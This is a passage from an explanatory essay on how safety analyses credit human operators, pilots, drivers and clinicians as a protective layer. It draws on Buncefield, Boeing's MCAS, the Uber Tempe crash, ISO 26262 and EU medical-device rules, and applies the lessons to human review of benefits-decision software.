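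The alarm also has to lead to an action that would prevent the accident. King describes an analysis of a fuel-gas heater that credited a high-temperature alarm with reducing the risk by a factor of 10. The site's manual told operators to check a steam valve, confirm that a bypass was closed and check the gas flow, but none of these steps would have stopped the temperature from rising. The manual described the consequence of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial, although the analysts had judged that the accident could kill up to 16 people. Operators had only a few minutes to act. King concludes that it would be more reasonable to assume the alarm layer always fails.

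Operators also need practice, because on a well-run site they may never have faced the emergency before. The Process Safety Leadership Group asks companies to test people in a way comparable to the functional tests they run on hardware, and to keep records. It gives no credit for occasional, informal checks, such as a worker glancing at a tank in passing.

Independence applies to every part of the function. An alarm that takes its reading from a failed tank gauge offers no protection, and an operator cannot respond by closing a valve that has jammed open. Chambers (2016) summarises a complete layer as "detect – think – do" in the meeting slides *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*. He adds that HSE would refuse credit if the operator shared a sensor or valve with another layer, or had other demands on their time. Many office reviewers would not meet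 the condition about other demands.

### Counting the same person twice

If an operator's mistake starts an accident, engineers conventionally assume that the same operator will not stop it later. Whatever caused the first error, such as fatigue, illness or bad instructions, may still be present when the alarm sounds. Bridges and colleagues, who generally favour counting operators as a safeguard, accept this rule. The Leadership Group allows an exception if a human reliability specialist has analysed the recovery in detail.

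Relying on one person to respond to two alarms raises a similar problem. King thinks it more defensible to count only one of the alarms as a layer of protection, but companies often counted both. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses from British fuel depots, 11 of which relied on two layers that each consisted of an alarm and an operator's response. The analysts had usually assumed, without evidence, that operators fail 10% of the time.

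Five of the 15 analyses gave each of the two layers a 19% chance of failure, which is the result if the equipment and the operator each fail 10% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). Multiplying the two layers' chances gives a 3.6% chance that both fail, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 28. But suppose one person answers both alarms and, when distracted, misses both. Both layers then fail whenever the operator does (10% of the time) and when an attentive operator gets no signal because both devices have failed (another 0.9%). The true factor is then about 9, so sharing one operator removes about two thirds of the calculated protection.

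Adding a second operator may not reduce errors much. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes an analysis in which one operator read a tank's level and another confirmed it by dipping the tank. The analysts assumed that each would make an error one time in a thousand, and multiplied the two figures to get a one in a million chance that both would. Chambers and Pearson rejected this because people who work together at a site are likely to influence each other. HSE specialists also considered one in a thousand a very low error rate for a single operator, which would need strong evidence.

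The Leadership Group suggests asking why a checker would spot an error that the first person missed. Suppose a worker has to open a valve and then call a colleague to check it. If the worker forgets the task, nobody calls the colleague. If the worker opens the wrong valve and leads the colleague to it, the colleague will confirm that it is open. The first worker may also take less care because a check is coming, a simple case of crowding out. If the company can't explain how the checker would succeed, the group recommends that it claim no risk reduction from the check.

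### Buncefield

All of these problems occurred together at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, describes the night of the accident in detail.

On December 10, 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck. All three high-level alarms took their readings from that gauge, so none could sound. Supervisors were used to waiting for the alarms, and no one noticed that the level on the screen had stopped rising. A separate switch should have closed the valves automatically when the tank was too full, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Nobody at the site knew this. The installers thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off.

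Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37. By 6:01, more than 250,000 litres had escaped and formed a huge cloud of vapour, which exploded. More than 40 people were injured but nobody died, and the fire burned for five days.

The supervisors had about two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, far more than the recommended minimum. But they could not easily detect the problem, because the control room had one screen for the gauging system and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows. There is evidence that they were also confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Even a supervisor who understood the danger would have had trouble acting. The emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected, and stopping the pipeline that fed the tank required phoning another terminal, relying on the faulty switch or pressing a button on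 a neighbouring site.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times in just over three months. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch, and supervisors had brought in an alarm clock, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full. According to the regulators, the gauge was unreliable and the switch often failed, and each problem made the site more dependent on the other device. Managers never examined the two problems together.

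Fatigue was also a problem. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, usually five in a row, and overtime sometimes brought the total to 84 hours in seven days. They resisted the hiring of another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay. In a table that Bridges and colleagues use to adjust error rates, working more than 80 hours a week multiplies a person's errors by 20. An analyst who used a standard published figure for operator error would not have accounted for this fatigue.

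According to Chambers, British fuel depots added an electromechanical final layer of protection afterwards. Operators still control the filling and respond to alarms, but the industry no longer treats their checks as the last defence against an overfill.

### Running without one of the layers

Under LOPA, any set of layers whose risk reductions multiply to 1,000 meets the target in the fuel-tank example, so a company can remove one layer if it strengthens another. In nuclear safety, the *Defence in Depth* report by the IAEA's advisory group (INSAG-10) is stricter about such trade-offs.

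Paragraph 22 requires the levels of defence to be independent, so that an equipment or human failure, or even a combination of failures at several levels, does not spread to the levels behind. Paragraph 23 adds that having several elements of defence "does not justify continued operation in the absence of one element". All elements should normally be available when a plant is producing power, and an appropriate number should be available at other times.

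Buncefield's managers did what paragraph 23 forbids. By early April 2004 they knew that Tank 912's previous high-level switch was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not fit a new switch until July. They also ran a busy neighbouring tank without a switch for at least nine months. In both cases the gauge, alarms and supervisors were still in place, which presumably made it easier to accept the lack of a working switch.

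INSAG-10 recognises that independent levels of defence are not always possible. For example, nobody can build a full set of backups against the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. In such cases it asks for extra precautions in the choice of materials, safety margins and inspections. It does not suggest that an operator could replace the missing backups.

IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) says the levels of defence should each be robust and, as far as is reasonably practicable, independent, especially the systems that control expected accidents and the measures for severe ones. It also counts operators' actions as a legitimate means of defence, alongside design features and procedures. Nuclear engineers rely on operators but restrict when that reliance can begin.

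### Grace periods

A grace period is the time after a fault during which the plant's design must not depend on human action. Operators may act during this time, but the plant must stay safe if they don't.

British nuclear inspectors expect safety systems to start automatically for faults that need a response in less than about 30 minutes, which is a common threshold. Some newer reactor designs give operators much longer. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to keep the core cool for 72 hours without operator action after the accidents that its design has to withstand.

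The control-room estimates cited by Bridges and colleagues help explain why half an hour is a sensible order of magnitude. A worker with 10 minutes to diagnose a problem is still estimated to get it wrong one time in ten, and a rushed wrong diagnosis can make matters worse, as it did at Three Mile Island. This fits INSAG-10, which leaves the first phase of an accident to automatic systems and relies on operators later.

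The limit of 10 caps the credit given to an operator, while a grace period allows no credit until a certain time has passed, however skilled the operator. Designers can also check that they have met a grace period requirement without estimating anyone's reliability.

### No credit, ten or more?

Practitioners disagree about how far to trust operators even when they meet the conditions. Many organisations are reluctant to count human responses at all because people make mistakes, according to Bridges and colleagues, who reply that instruments fail too. A person can also recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown, which an automatic trip cannot do.

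Their best evidence comes from drills at three companies. Supervisors and engineers handed operators a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. In 98 drills covering 12 tasks, operators always responded correctly within the time allowed, usually in less than half of it.

This is encouraging, but each task had only 5 to 12 drills. Showing a 90% success rate with 95% confidence takes 29 drills without a failure, by the calculation used earlier for planted errors. Five successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. If all 98 drills measure the same underlying ability, the failure rate is probably below about 3%. Bridges and colleagues argue that a site can test a sample of responses because people handle similar ones in similar ways. That seems reasonable for near-identical tasks, but less so for tasks that differ in difficulty.

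The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice an alarm among many others, because each operator was handed a card instead. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real emergency. Doubling 3% gives 6%, which leaves some room for missed alarms and faulty equipment within a factor of 10. That doesn't support a factor of 100, and they don't claim one. They say the best that companies can expect is about one failure in ten, or slightly better, and they accept no credit if the calculated rate is worse than that. They work for a consultancy that advises companies on such analyses, so their restraint carries some weight.

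Chambers and Pearson are more sceptical. They think an operator's reliability is almost certainly less predictable than that of equipment, because it can change from hour to hour with fatigue, stress or complacency. A long-term average could therefore be accurate but still be a poor guide to a particular night shift. Chambers also worries that trying to quantify human error draws attention away from finding barriers against it.

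Those barriers can be cheap. Bridges and colleagues list a captive key that a worker can remove from one valve only when that valve is in a safe position, and that then unlocks the next valve. They credit it with reducing risk by a factor of 100 and put its cost at $500 to $1,000. A pipe elbow that can connect to only one line at a time is credited with a factor of 1,000. A company working to justify a factor of 10 for an operator may do better to install one of these devices.

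On this evidence, the right starting assumption is that operators provide no risk reduction, and a factor of 10 is a fair maximum for a well-drilled response to a clear alarm. HSE does not rule out larger claims, but the drill results fall well short of supporting one. Removing people altogether would also raise concerns, because HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls for detailed inspection wherever an automatic safety system is the only means of reducing a risk.

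### From alarms to software review

The supplier of the cheaper benefits system needs reviewers who catch 80% of its errors, cutting them by a factor of 5. That is within the chemical industry's limit of 10, so the claim is not absurd. But the radiologists who saw bad suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment caught only 20% to 46% of them, a factor of less than 2. A buyer who assumed a factor of 10 by default would greatly overestimate most reviewers.

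A benefits reviewer's task is also harder than a plant operator's in one important way, because the reviewer has to notice a problem before deciding what to do, and the file usually looks like every other file. The operator gets an alarm for a particular danger and has written instructions for responding to it. If the reviewer works only from the documents and reasoning that the system used, the Leadership Group's question about the checker has no good answer.

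The office does have better opportunities to measure how often its reviewers catch errors. An operator may face a critical alarm once in a career, whereas reviewers of the cheaper system see thousands of errors a year, so the office can estimate their catch rate from real work as well as from tests. The office's mistakes are also usually easier to reverse than those that cause an explosion, because a claimant can appeal, though appealing takes some money and causes some worry.

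A tenfold reduction in errors may also not be enough when errors are frequent. It would cut overfills of the fuel tank from one a decade to one a century, but would still leave 500 wrong decisions a year in the cheaper benefits system. An office should therefore first decide how many errors it can tolerate, as the chemical engineers do, and then work out what the reviewers and the software must each contribute.

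The rule against counting the same person twice is easy to apply to casework. If the caseworker who approved a decision also handles the appeal, the office should not count the appeal as a separate layer. Nor should it count a team leader's sign-off on a batch if the team leader relied on the caseworker's summary.

Paragraph 23 would be more disruptive. An office that bought the cheaper system because reviewers would check its decisions should hold claims when half the reviewers are ill or a backlog builds up. Many offices would be tempted to let the software's decisions go out unchecked for a week, since late payments also hurt claimants. A manager who expects to face that choice should count it against the cheaper system before buying.

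Grace periods matter most where people monitor software instead of approving each output. Suppose the office's software sends out decisions overnight and staff review the results at 9 a.m. If a faulty update arrives at 6 p.m., nobody will intervene for 15 hours. The software needs an automatic limit for those hours, such as a halt if refusals rise well above their normal rate. The office should test that limit assuming no one is watching.

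## Aircraft and cars whose designers relied on a person to step in

Aircraft and car designers usually account for the pilot or driver earlier than chemical engineers account for an operator, when they rate how serious a failure would be. If they expect the pilot or driver to handle the failure, it gets a milder rating, which permits a simpler or less reliable design. A chemical engineer who relies on an operator has to enter a number for that person's reliability, which regulators can cap, but the analysis of an aircraft or car may never state how often the person will succeed. This makes the designers' reliance on that person easy to miss.

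### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX is an updated version of an older airliner, with larger engines. During design, Boeing found that the engines would tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

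The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined how Boeing had assessed the MCAS software. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, explains that MCAS acted when pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor's reading exceeded a threshold. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

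Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

### How the pilots lowered the hazard rating

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and worse failures must be rarer. By convention, a major failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, meaning it could reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

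That rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with ordinary use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately re-trim the aircraft, adjusting the stabiliser to take the load off the control column. If the nose-down movement continued, Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim and then trimming by hand. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed them.

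The guidance called for "immediate action" without giving a number of seconds. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report* describes Boeing documents that put a typical reaction at about four seconds and recorded that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. The major rating therefore depended on a difference of a few seconds in how quickly a surprised crew responded.

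The rating affected how many sensors the design needed. US certification rules forbid designs in which the failure of a single component could cause a catastrophe, but this ban doesn't cover failures rated major. Boeing could let MCAS rely on one sensor only because it assumed that pilots would recover if that sensor failed and triggered the system.

By a rough calculation, this credited the crew with reducing the risk of a crash by a factor of 10,000, whereas British inspectors ordinarily allow a plant operator a factor of 10. The calculation assumes that a false activation destroys the aircraft unless the pilots recover. If false activations occur once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure, keeping crashes to one in a billion hours requires pilots to recover from all but one in 10,000 of them. The FAA's categories were not designed for this multiplication.

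### What the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced

Boeing tested its assumptions in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faults that might cause the movement, such as a bad sensor, so the pilots had none of the other warnings a bad sensor would produce.

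The NTSB describes three flights on which MCAS activated because of a false reading:

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several activations, then switched off the electric trim and flew with manual trim | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 activations, but the last few only in part | All 189 people died |
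| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | About 59° | Countered the first activation in part and the second fully, then apparently switched off the electric trim and later turned it back on | All 157 people died |

On all three flights, the bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The same sensor failure created the emergency and made it harder for the crew to recognise. The pilots were therefore not independent of the failure, although Boeing had treated them as a separate defence against it. None of the three crews began the runaway stabiliser procedure at the first activation.

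The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. In November 2018 the FAA had ordered changes to the flight manual that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to switch off the trim and leave it off. The crew discussed the trim switches and apparently turned them off, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight recorder shows brief electric trim commands about half a minute before impact, which suggests the trim had been switched back on. MCAS pushed the nose down five seconds after those commands.

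These accounts come from preliminary accident reports. When the NTSB published its recommendations, it said it had analysed only the gap between the pilots' actions and what Boeing and the FAA had assumed, not the actions themselves. Three flights are a very small sample, but they are enough to rule out extreme confidence that crews would recover. If crews failed to recover in only one of every 10,000 activations, the chance of two failures in three activations would be about 3 in 100 million.

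### What changed in aircraft certification

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. It asked that Boeing, and then all makers of large airliners certified in the United States, reassess every case in which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unintended control movement. The manufacturers were to consider all the alerts that might appear at the same time, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were for displays that show the crew which problem to deal with first.

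The need for better methods had been known since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. For the next 17 years, manufacturers could assume that pilots would respond correctly, without a standard way to test that assumption.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires a safety assessment that considers realistic pilot response times when a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing airliner, as Boeing did with the MAX. The manufacturer must give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions and update the assessment after later design changes. The update requirement matters because Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016 and kept the same hazard rating after trying the change in a simulator. The law also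 required new airliners to have a modern crew-alerting system after a two-year deadline. In 2022 Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, in return for other safety improvements.

Boeing also had to change MCAS itself before the MAX could fly again (FAA, 2021). The revised software compares readings from both sensors and does not act if they disagree by too much. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. With these changes, a crew's slow reaction to one bad sensor should no longer lead to a crash.

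The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 26, 2024, standardises how manufacturers assess the systems of large airliners for new certifications. The accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, still lets manufacturers count a crew's response when they rate a failure, but they should not use crew action "in lieu of appropriate system design". They should also work out what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, which is close to the deletion test described earlier. If the result would be severe, they need to examine the warnings and the crew's likely response more closely.

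The guidance does not specify how many seconds a manufacturer may assume a pilot will take to react. Broderick reports in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. Anyone judging a certification case in 2026 should ask which version the manufacturer used and whether it measured response times with the full set of alerts.

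### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

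| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It kept changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
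| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber was relying on the operators to handle a common situation that its software could not handle.

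Uber had also limited the software's emergency braking. The one-second pause was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms and give the operator time to take over. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely, not just to make the impact less severe. Its braking was limited to 0.71 g, although the car could brake at about 0.92 g.

The operator therefore had to notice the danger without help. From 44 mph, the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking, but the software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact and did not alert the operator for another second. An operator who waited for the alert would have had about 0.2 seconds to act.

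Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got broadly the same result in a closed-track test.

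### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. The NTSB concluded that the tablet made recording simpler, but that the remaining operator had more to do and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or discourage distraction.

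A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It could not say how often it had checked, so the share of offenders it caught is unknown. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator involved in the crash.

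That operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds during an earlier lap of the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

By the night of the crash, Uber had no second operator in the car and little supervision of the one who remained. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking and restricted its own. Each of these decisions left more to the same person. A reviewer who looked at only one of them might have accepted it because an operator was in the car, without noticing that the same operator was also the justification for the others. Counting one plant operator as the response to two alarms is a similar mistake, but Uber had no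 formal safety plan in which anyone could have spotted it.

### Findings, motives and blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

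The investigators did not find that Uber had knowingly traded safety for money. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system: the two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and ran both systems together. This shows that the problem could be solved, but not why Uber hadn't solved it earlier.

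Uber described the move to one operator as an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars. This suggests that the company wanted to collect data faster with the same staff, though the NTSB made no finding about motive. An assessor does not need to establish the motive, because the car had fewer protections and depended more on one person whatever Uber intended.

The NTSB does not decide who is legally liable. Uber settled with the victim's family less than two weeks after the crash, and Arizona prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

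The outcome looks like one of Elish's moral crumple zones, since the person nearest the machine took the criminal blame. It fits less well than her other cases because this operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop watching, because it had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones.

### Controllability in ISO 26262

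Car makers have a formal way to count the driver as a safeguard. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where it could happen) and controllability. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines controllability as the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training, to avoid the harm.

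The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. Severity runs from 0 to 3, exposure from 0 to 4, and controllability from 0 (controllable in general) to 3 (difficult or impossible to control). Engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower, or any rating is zero, the event gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough.

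Suppose a lane-centring system, which steers to keep the car in its lane, stops steering enough at highway speed. Someone could die, so severity is 3, and cars spend a lot of time on highways, so exposure is 4. The level then depends entirely on the driver:

| What the engineers expect of the driver | Controllability | Total | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can easily correct the steering | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
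| Can normally correct it | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| May be unable to correct it | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

In 2018, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, published such an analysis, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. It covered five hazards, including the one above. Four of the five needed only ASIL B when an engaged driver supervised the automation, but all five needed ASIL D when the driver was not paying attention.

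The fifth hazard was that the system would steer too hard and take the car out of its lane. This hazard required ASIL D even with an attentive driver. The analysis assumed no limit on how hard the system could turn the wheel. A limit could let the driver overpower a fault, but it might also prevent the system from following sharper bends. Designers can count the person as a safeguard only if that person can overpower the system, as pilots can now do with the revised MCAS by using the control column.

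### The case for counting the driver

Drivers recover from many faults. If cruise control cuts out on an open road, almost any driver can press the accelerator. A car maker that built cruise control to the same standard as the steering would spend money that might prevent more deaths elsewhere. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that removing the driver's contribution raises costs, because the automation depends on existing parts, which must then meet a higher safety level along with the new ones.

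The standard also gives fairly modest credit for a driver's ability to step in. As a guide, it associates a controllability rating of 1 with at least 99% of drivers avoiding harm, and a rating of 2 with at least 90%. Moving from ASIL D to ASIL B relaxes the target for random hardware failures by a factor of 10, from 10 to 100 failures per billion hours. A driver who really recovers 99% of the time reduces the risk by a factor of 100, which more than offsets the higher failure rate. But the lower level also permits less rigorous software development, and the effect of that is hard to quantify.

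The driver's rating can rest on little evidence. The standard suggests that 20 test drivers who all cope are appropriate evidence for a rating of 2, though according to the standard such a test shows only that about 85% of drivers would cope. Showing with 95% confidence that 99% would cope would take 299 drivers without a failure, by the calculation used earlier for planted errors. Engineers therefore rely largely on judgement for the rating that gives the driver the most credit.

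Relying on the driver can also make the reasoning circular. NHTSA notes that an unintended swerve caused by the brakes may get a lower rating because the driver can still steer, while the same swerve caused by the steering may get a higher one. The lower rating is sound if the two systems fail separately, but if a shared power supply or computer can disable both, the driver may have no way to recover.

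### When the driver is supervising

The definition of controllability is based on a person who is already driving, with hands on the wheel, eyes on the road and a feel for how the car is behaving. Someone supervising automation may have none of these, even though they are still legally the driver.

At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car asks for help, and at Levels 4 and 5 the car doesn't need a driver to take over. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* says that controllability will generally get the worst rating from Level 3 upwards. Level 2 is harder to rate because engineers can assume in the safety analysis that the driver is paying attention, whether or not the design ensures it.

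NHTSA's analysts thought it was wrong to make that assumption automatically, since drivers were already misusing Level 2 systems. They cited a study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, and others suggesting that drivers need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 300 metres in 10. An assessor should ask which kind of response the design needs, because a quick movement of the wheel doesn't mean the driver understands the situation.

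Monitoring the driver helps only if the car does something safe when the driver stops paying attention. At the time of the analysis, many systems responded by switching off. NHTSA identified this as a possible hazard because, for a moment, neither the car nor the driver may be steering.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose replacing the driver's contribution in cars at Levels 4 and 5 with a rating of "transferability", the car's ability to hand control to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. A car maker would have to report how often this succeeds, for which faults and conditions, and with what sample size, and would use the cautious end of the estimate. It would also have to compare the performance claimed for the design with what the car can achieve on a real road, where a blocked hard shoulder may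 leave it nowhere to stop.

This proposal is not part of ISO 26262. It comes from six engineers, three of them at a company that develops self-driving trucks. It would require much better evidence about a machine that takes over than ISO 26262 requires about a person who does. There is no good reason for the difference. A car maker that wants credit for a supervising driver could report the same kinds of evidence, including how often drivers recover after an hour of uneventful supervision.

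### Supervised driving since 2023

Regulators have increasingly treated keeping the driver attentive as the car maker's responsibility. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings in Autopilot, its Level 2 system, after NHTSA found that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the new software had continued to crash.

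In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The agency asked, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. If a car turns into oncoming traffic without warning, even an attentive driver may react too late, so better driver monitoring would not solve the problem.

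Many countries outside the United States follow United Nations vehicle regulations, including one on driver assistance that took effect in 2024. It requires systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if not. Amendments in 2025 allowed cars to begin some manoeuvres on motorways themselves, with the driver still responsible. This goes further than Tesla's 2015 idea that the driver should approve each lane change, because the driver now has to stop a bad manoeuvre instead of deciding whether to start it. After a fatal crash in March 2025 drew attention to how companies were advertising supervised systems, China published a draft mandatory standard for them in September.

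Courts have also begun to divide the blame between drivers and manufacturers. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The verdict shows that a company may be liable even if it warned drivers to stay attentive, when it could foresee that they would ignore the warning, though one verdict doesn't settle the law.

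The available data does not show how well drivers supervise. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automation, but the reports do not include the miles driven with each system. In June 2025 the agency narrowed the range of crashes that makers of Level 2 systems must report, so a fall in reported crashes after that date could reflect the new rules. Tesla publishes miles driven per crash, but people use its systems in different places and conditions than when they drive manually. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, said it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

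An assessor needs to know what share of the car's errors drivers catch. Car makers are well placed to estimate this, because many of their cars record when the driver takes over and what happened just before. They would have to separate takeovers that prevented a crash from those made out of caution or convenience, and count the errors that drivers missed but that caused no harm. Until a maker can show this figure for ordinary customers on ordinary journeys, its safety analysis should use the rating for a driver who is not paying attention.

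## Medical devices and software that a clinician is expected to check

European law requires the manufacturer of a medical device to remove as much risk as possible before relying on the doctor, nurse or patient who will use the device. Under American law, by contrast, some medical software may not count as a regulated device if a clinician can review the reasons for its recommendations.

### Safe design first, instructions last

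*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, ranks risk controls by priority. Manufacturers must first eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture. For risks that remain, they must add protection measures where appropriate, including alarms if necessary. Last, they must provide safety information, such as warnings and precautions, and any training that users need.

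ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, uses the same order. Jos van Vroonhoven (2022), who works for the device maker Philips, gives examples in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*. A manufacturer can design a single-use device so that nobody can use it twice, or print a warning against reuse, which works only if the user reads and obeys it.

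The order only partly separates machines from people, because an alarm counts as a protection measure but protects a patient only if someone responds. The standard deals with this by requiring manufacturers to verify that each risk control is effective. It has no equivalent of the British limit on how much credit a chemical company can ordinarily claim for an operator.

The regulation also limits what manufacturers may assume about users. Manufacturers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, users' training and physical condition, and where users will work. A company that sells a monitor for a busy ward at night can't base its analysis on a rested nurse with one patient.

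Under the regulation, reducing a risk "as far as possible" means reducing it until any further reduction would worsen the balance of benefits and risks. For example, a lock that prevents overdoses might also delay an urgent dose. Cost is a weaker reason to stop. In *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), BSI, the British standards body and device certifier, advises manufacturers not to use economic practicability to justify an unnecessary risk.

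### Does a warning reduce risk?

Suppose cancer software recommends a dangerous drug for 2 in every 1,000 patients, and half of those patients would be harmed if they received it. The risk of harm is 1 in 1,000. A filter that checks the patient's record and blocks 95% of these recommendations would reduce the risk to 1 in 20,000. A sentence in the manual telling doctors to check for bleeding might instead halve the original risk, to 1 in 2,000, or do nothing. The manufacturer would like to know how much risk reduction it may claim for that sentence.

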